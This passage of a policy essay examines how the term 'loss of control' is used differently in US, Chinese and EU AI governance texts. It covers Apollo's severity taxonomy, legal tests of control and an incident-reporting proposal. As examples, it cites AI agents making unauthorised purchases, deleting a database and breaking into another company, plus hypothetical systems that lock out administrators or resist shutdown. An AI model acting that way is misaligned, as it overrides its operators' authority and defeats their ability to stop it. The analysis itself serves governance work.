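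Philosophers of law have a more ambitious version of this idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing why. Two neighbours can both vote for a lower speed limit, one to protect children and the other to reduce traffic noise. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed such agreements for AI policy, where researchers worried about present harms and those worried about the distant future often want similar measures.

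The United States and China could cooperate in the same way. Both might want developers to keep weapons material out of training data, which American officials would call preventing misuse and Chinese officials might call preventing *shikong*. If they first had to agree on the theory behind the measure, they might never agree on the measure itself. A loose term also lets a government discuss a danger without admitting that its own companies could cause it, which is very useful when each side suspects the other of using safety to gain an advantage.

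Loose wording may also last longer than precise wording. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2021) argues that attempts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technology. He tested this in a randomised trial with 450 trained legal professionals, varying how new the technology was, how precise the law was and what political incentives the participants had. His concern applies to AI, where a definition written for a single chatbot might not cover 1,200 agents that organise themselves on a message board.

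Precision can also deter countries from joining an agreement. Using a theoretical model of environmental agreements, Kassab's *Agree to Disagree* finds that attracting more countries requires more ambiguity when their institutional capacities are evenly distributed. But when the distribution is skewed, greater precision is likely to attract more of them.

### When loose wording stops helping

In an incompletely theorized agreement, people settle on an action without having to agree on the reasons for it, as when neighbours support the same speed limit for different reasons. A promise to "prevent loss of control" settles only the wording and leaves the action open. Stix and Maas recognise the danger that vague principles lead to no action, and they see incompletely theorized agreements as brittle stopgaps. Their position is compatible with the call for clearer definitions in the Apollo study,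 which Charlotte Stix later led.

Canfil's results don't support every kind of looseness either. He distinguishes "convergent" flexibility, which tends to produce consensus, from "divergent" flexibility, which leads to disputes. A general word such as "vehicle" is plausibly convergent, since most people would apply it to a new kind of electric scooter. "Loss of control" seems closer to "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money. Readers who choose different meanings are talking about different things, rather than applying one broad idea to a new case.

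Ambiguity also works best when all parties know about it. PONARS Eurasia's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations*, by the Moscow political analyst Mikhail Troitskiy, argues that ambiguity can do good if the parties practise it "consensually". *Against clarity again with some Stebbing*, an essay on the diplomatic theorist Dražen Pehar, likewise stresses that the parties to an ambiguous peace agreement are not fooled by it. American and Chinese negotiators who have read each other's documents could choose "loss of control" knowing that it has two meanings, but negotiators who rely on a translation might not realise that the term is ambiguous.

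Even ambiguity that the parties knowingly accept can cause trouble once they have to carry out the agreement. The Brookings article blames it for endless delays and renegotiation in the Israeli-Palestinian peace process of the 1990s, when the parties argued over what provisions meant. It contrasts that process with the 1978 framework between Egypt and Israel, which specified a full Israeli withdrawal from Sinai in return for security provisions and led to a treaty the next year. The article is an opinion piece against a particular American plan, and the two conflicts differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

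*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) offers stronger evidence. Whether vague wording weakens compliance is usually hard to tell, because governments reserve it for duties they already dislike. Linos and Pegram found an exception in the Paris Principles of 1991, a non-binding standard for national human rights institutions. A handful of practitioners wrote it in a couple of days, and governments had almost no chance to weaken the text. Linos and Pegram then checked 22 safeguards in 107 countries.

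According to a summary for Good Authority, the probability of a country adopting a provision rose from 55% to 74% if the Principles strongly recommended it, but stayed the same or fell if the recommendation was weak. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states ignored or cut back the flexible ones. A Chilean minister cited the wording to explain why his country's institution would not hear individual complaints, since the Principles did not make that power "indispensable".

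The comparison with "loss of control" isn't exact, because Linos and Pegram compared "shall" with "may", and a duty to report could be firm but still leave unclear what must be reported. But the Chilean case shows that officials look for flexibility in a text and use it.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to report every "loss of control" through their new incident channel. A Chinese official who had read Framework 2.0 might report that a chatbot had given an extremist correct instructions for making a nerve agent. An American official might not report the same kind of event at home, because it counts as misuse in American texts. Both officials would have followed the agreement as they understood it, but each government might suspect the other of bad faith. The same difference in meaning could go unnoticed in a declaration for years without hurting anyone.

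### Apollo's three degrees

The most developed remedy addresses how serious an event has to be to count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues distinguish between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

| Degree | What it covers | Economic loss | Concrete scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
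| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all humanity, such as extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

The deleted database is a deviation, and so is a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without permission after a user asked it only to find the cheapest option. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI system resists and recovery is slow.

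Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, which they defined as passages that told a detailed story or explained in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome. They derived their degrees of loss of control from the 12 scenarios that were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. For six of these they found an existing estimate for a similar disaster, and for the other six they made rough calculations of their own.

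The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a different source, a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the nation. It classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, a figure Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. They chose the assessment's highest economic threshold. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million.

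They plotted the scenarios on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, on which $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. The formula is:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points, and the threshold is 62 points. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, roughly 20 times the threshold cost. A $10 billion boundary would therefore fit the scenarios just as well.

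Stix and colleagues conclude from the lack of scenarios involving less damage that "loss of control" does not cover small events. They use this to argue that the drafters of the EU Code probably did not mean to include the deleted database, even though the wording could cover it. But people who write about the future of advanced AI tend to describe catastrophes, so a shortage of minor accidents in their work is weak evidence of what the term means. Stix and colleagues' other reason, that the Code is about systemic risks, is more convincing.

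Economic loss is also a poor measure of whether people can regain control. The graph has one axis for severity and another for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. A model that hid on servers where nobody could find it and did no damage for a year would therefore score very low for persistence, while a mistake that wiped out $50 billion in five minutes before an engineer stopped it with a single command would score high. Dollar figures can also understate suffering in poor countries, where the same disaster destroys cheaper property.

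Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect measure and suggest that others try health or wellbeing. Apollo Research calls the taxonomy approximate and presents it mainly as a vocabulary. That vocabulary is useful because officials who treat all degrees of loss of control alike could overreact to minor failures and underprepare for serious crises. The taxonomy would work less well as a trigger for reports, since nobody knows an incident's final cost on its first day. The Hugging Face attack was a deviation unless it cost far more than anyone has reported, so officials who waited for $1.4 billion in losses would have ignored it.

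The three degrees of loss of control don't separate the two meanings, because a pandemic could do just as much harm whether it was planned by an escaped AI system or by a terrorist using an obedient chatbot. A writer who uses "bounded loss of control" still has to say what is no longer controlled, such as an AI system.

### New definitions and parallel glossaries

Researchers keep proposing new definitions, and some would make the ambiguity worse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting and achieving goals, so nobody has to specify what is being controlled. By this definition, a company loses control when its agent ignores an order, and a government loses control when terrorists learn what it wanted to keep from them. This may be the best account of what the two meanings share, but a regulator needs to know what is being controlled to choose between an off switch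 and a filter on training data.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) does specify what control is lost over. It says that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably "predict or steer" an AI system's behaviour. Developers can't predict everything a chatbot will write, so the word "predict" could make this definition very broad, and the paper itself examines only systems that seek power. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives one reason agreement is so difficult. It has to treat separately the perspectives of three groups on the term: AI safety practitioners, writers on existential risk and engineers of safety-critical systems.

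The parallel glossaries from Brookings and Tsinghua are a more modest approach, since each side keeps its own usage. A negotiator can read both entries for "loss of control" and see that only the Chinese one includes weapons knowledge. The glossaries would be more useful if the two institutions added a short joint note to each pair of entries, explaining where they differ and which phrase to use instead. The glossaries are also unofficial, so officials don't have to follow them.

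### Legal tests of control

Li Qiang's entry in the Tsinghua CISS glossary suggests applying the legal tests of "overall" and "effective" control to AI systems. A company would have overall control of an agent if it supported the agent and organised its actions, but effective control only of acts it had directly ordered.

The overall control and effective control tests give sensible results for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI organised and equipped the agents for its own hacking test, so it had something like overall control of them when the test began. It did not order them to break into another company, so it lacked effective control of the attack. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the human operators chose the goals and supervised the work, which looks like overall control. Whether they had effective control of a given theft would depend on whether they specifically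 ordered it.

But the stricter test would be almost useless for everyday AI agents. People use agents so that they don't have to order every step. If effective control required a direct order for each act, an agent that booked the right train in a sensible way would be outside its user's effective control.

A more serious problem is that the test depends on who gave an order, while loss of control over AI depends on whether anybody can still intervene. If an extremist ordered an agent to copy itself across the internet and ignore all later commands, he would pass the test for effective control because he directly ordered what it did, even though nobody could then stop it. Li's analogy could therefore help a court decide who should answer for the damage, but it wouldn't help an emergency team decide whether control has been lost. It also doesn't apply to weapons knowledge.

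### A common way to report incidents

Two governments can report incidents to each other without sharing a definition. Graylin and colleagues describe such a proposal from a session at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. It borrows from private international law, the rules that courts use when a dispute involves more than one country. For example, a French court can deal with a marriage that took place in Japan, although the two countries have different marriage laws. Under the proposal, governments would keep their own AI laws and agree on a common list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds for urgency.

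The proposal's model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules and signals for operating close to each other. Graylin values it as a precedent because the two sides expected to remain adversaries. He reports that the Chinese experts he met were willing to cooperate, but that the main obstacle was their doubt that the United States would keep its promises. He also thinks Washington lacks the officials to run such an arrangement and the political support to sustain it.

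A reporting form would not need the words "loss of control", and either government could file the completed report under whatever heading it chose. The form could ask what the AI system did, who had instructed it, whether anyone could still direct or stop it, and whether anyone had gained restricted knowledge of weapons. For the Hugging Face attack, the answers would have described an unauthorised intrusion by agents that OpenAI could still shut down, with no known spread of weapons knowledge. For the chatbot and the nerve agent, they would describe a chatbot that followed instructions and disclosed dangerous weapons knowledge.

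This form would also handle uncertainty better, because a company that didn't yet know who or what had started an attack could leave that answer blank and report the rest. Governments could still lie on the form, and some would hesitate to tell a rival exactly which weapons question a model had answered. They might agree to report only that such a leak had occurred.

### Three sentences rewritten

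Most texts don't need a new taxonomy, only a subject and an object. The EU Code's definition, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", leaves open which humans it means and whether losing one ability is enough. A clearer version would be:

> The company responsible for a model can no longer reliably direct it, can no longer change it, or can no longer shut it down.

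This version would include a stolen model that obeys the thief, a case the original wording left undecided. If the drafters wanted to leave theft to the Code's security rules, they could replace "The company responsible for a model can no longer" with "Nobody can any longer".

Framework 2.0 asks developers to test whether a model poses "a potential risk of loss of control", in the English version that Tsinghua CISS reproduces. The Chinese text specifies *technical* loss of control, so the drafters probably meant something like this:

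> Developers should regularly test whether a model could act in ways that its operators cannot correct or stop.

The sentence appears in a passage that also mentions nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings. If the drafters also wanted to cover weapons knowledge, they would need to add a second sentence in which they ask developers to test whether the model could help someone make such weapons. A developer could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

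The title of the framework's weapons entry, "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of the listed weapons, identifies what gets out of control but not who loses control of it or who gains it. As a full sentence, it could read:

> Governments can no longer keep terrorists and extremists from using AI models to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles.

An American official would immediately recognise this as misuse and proliferation, and a Chinese official could still call it *shikong*. The drafters might object to the first word, since few governments like to admit in writing that they have lost control. They could begin with "Existing control systems", which the entry already uses, and then list the systems they mean.
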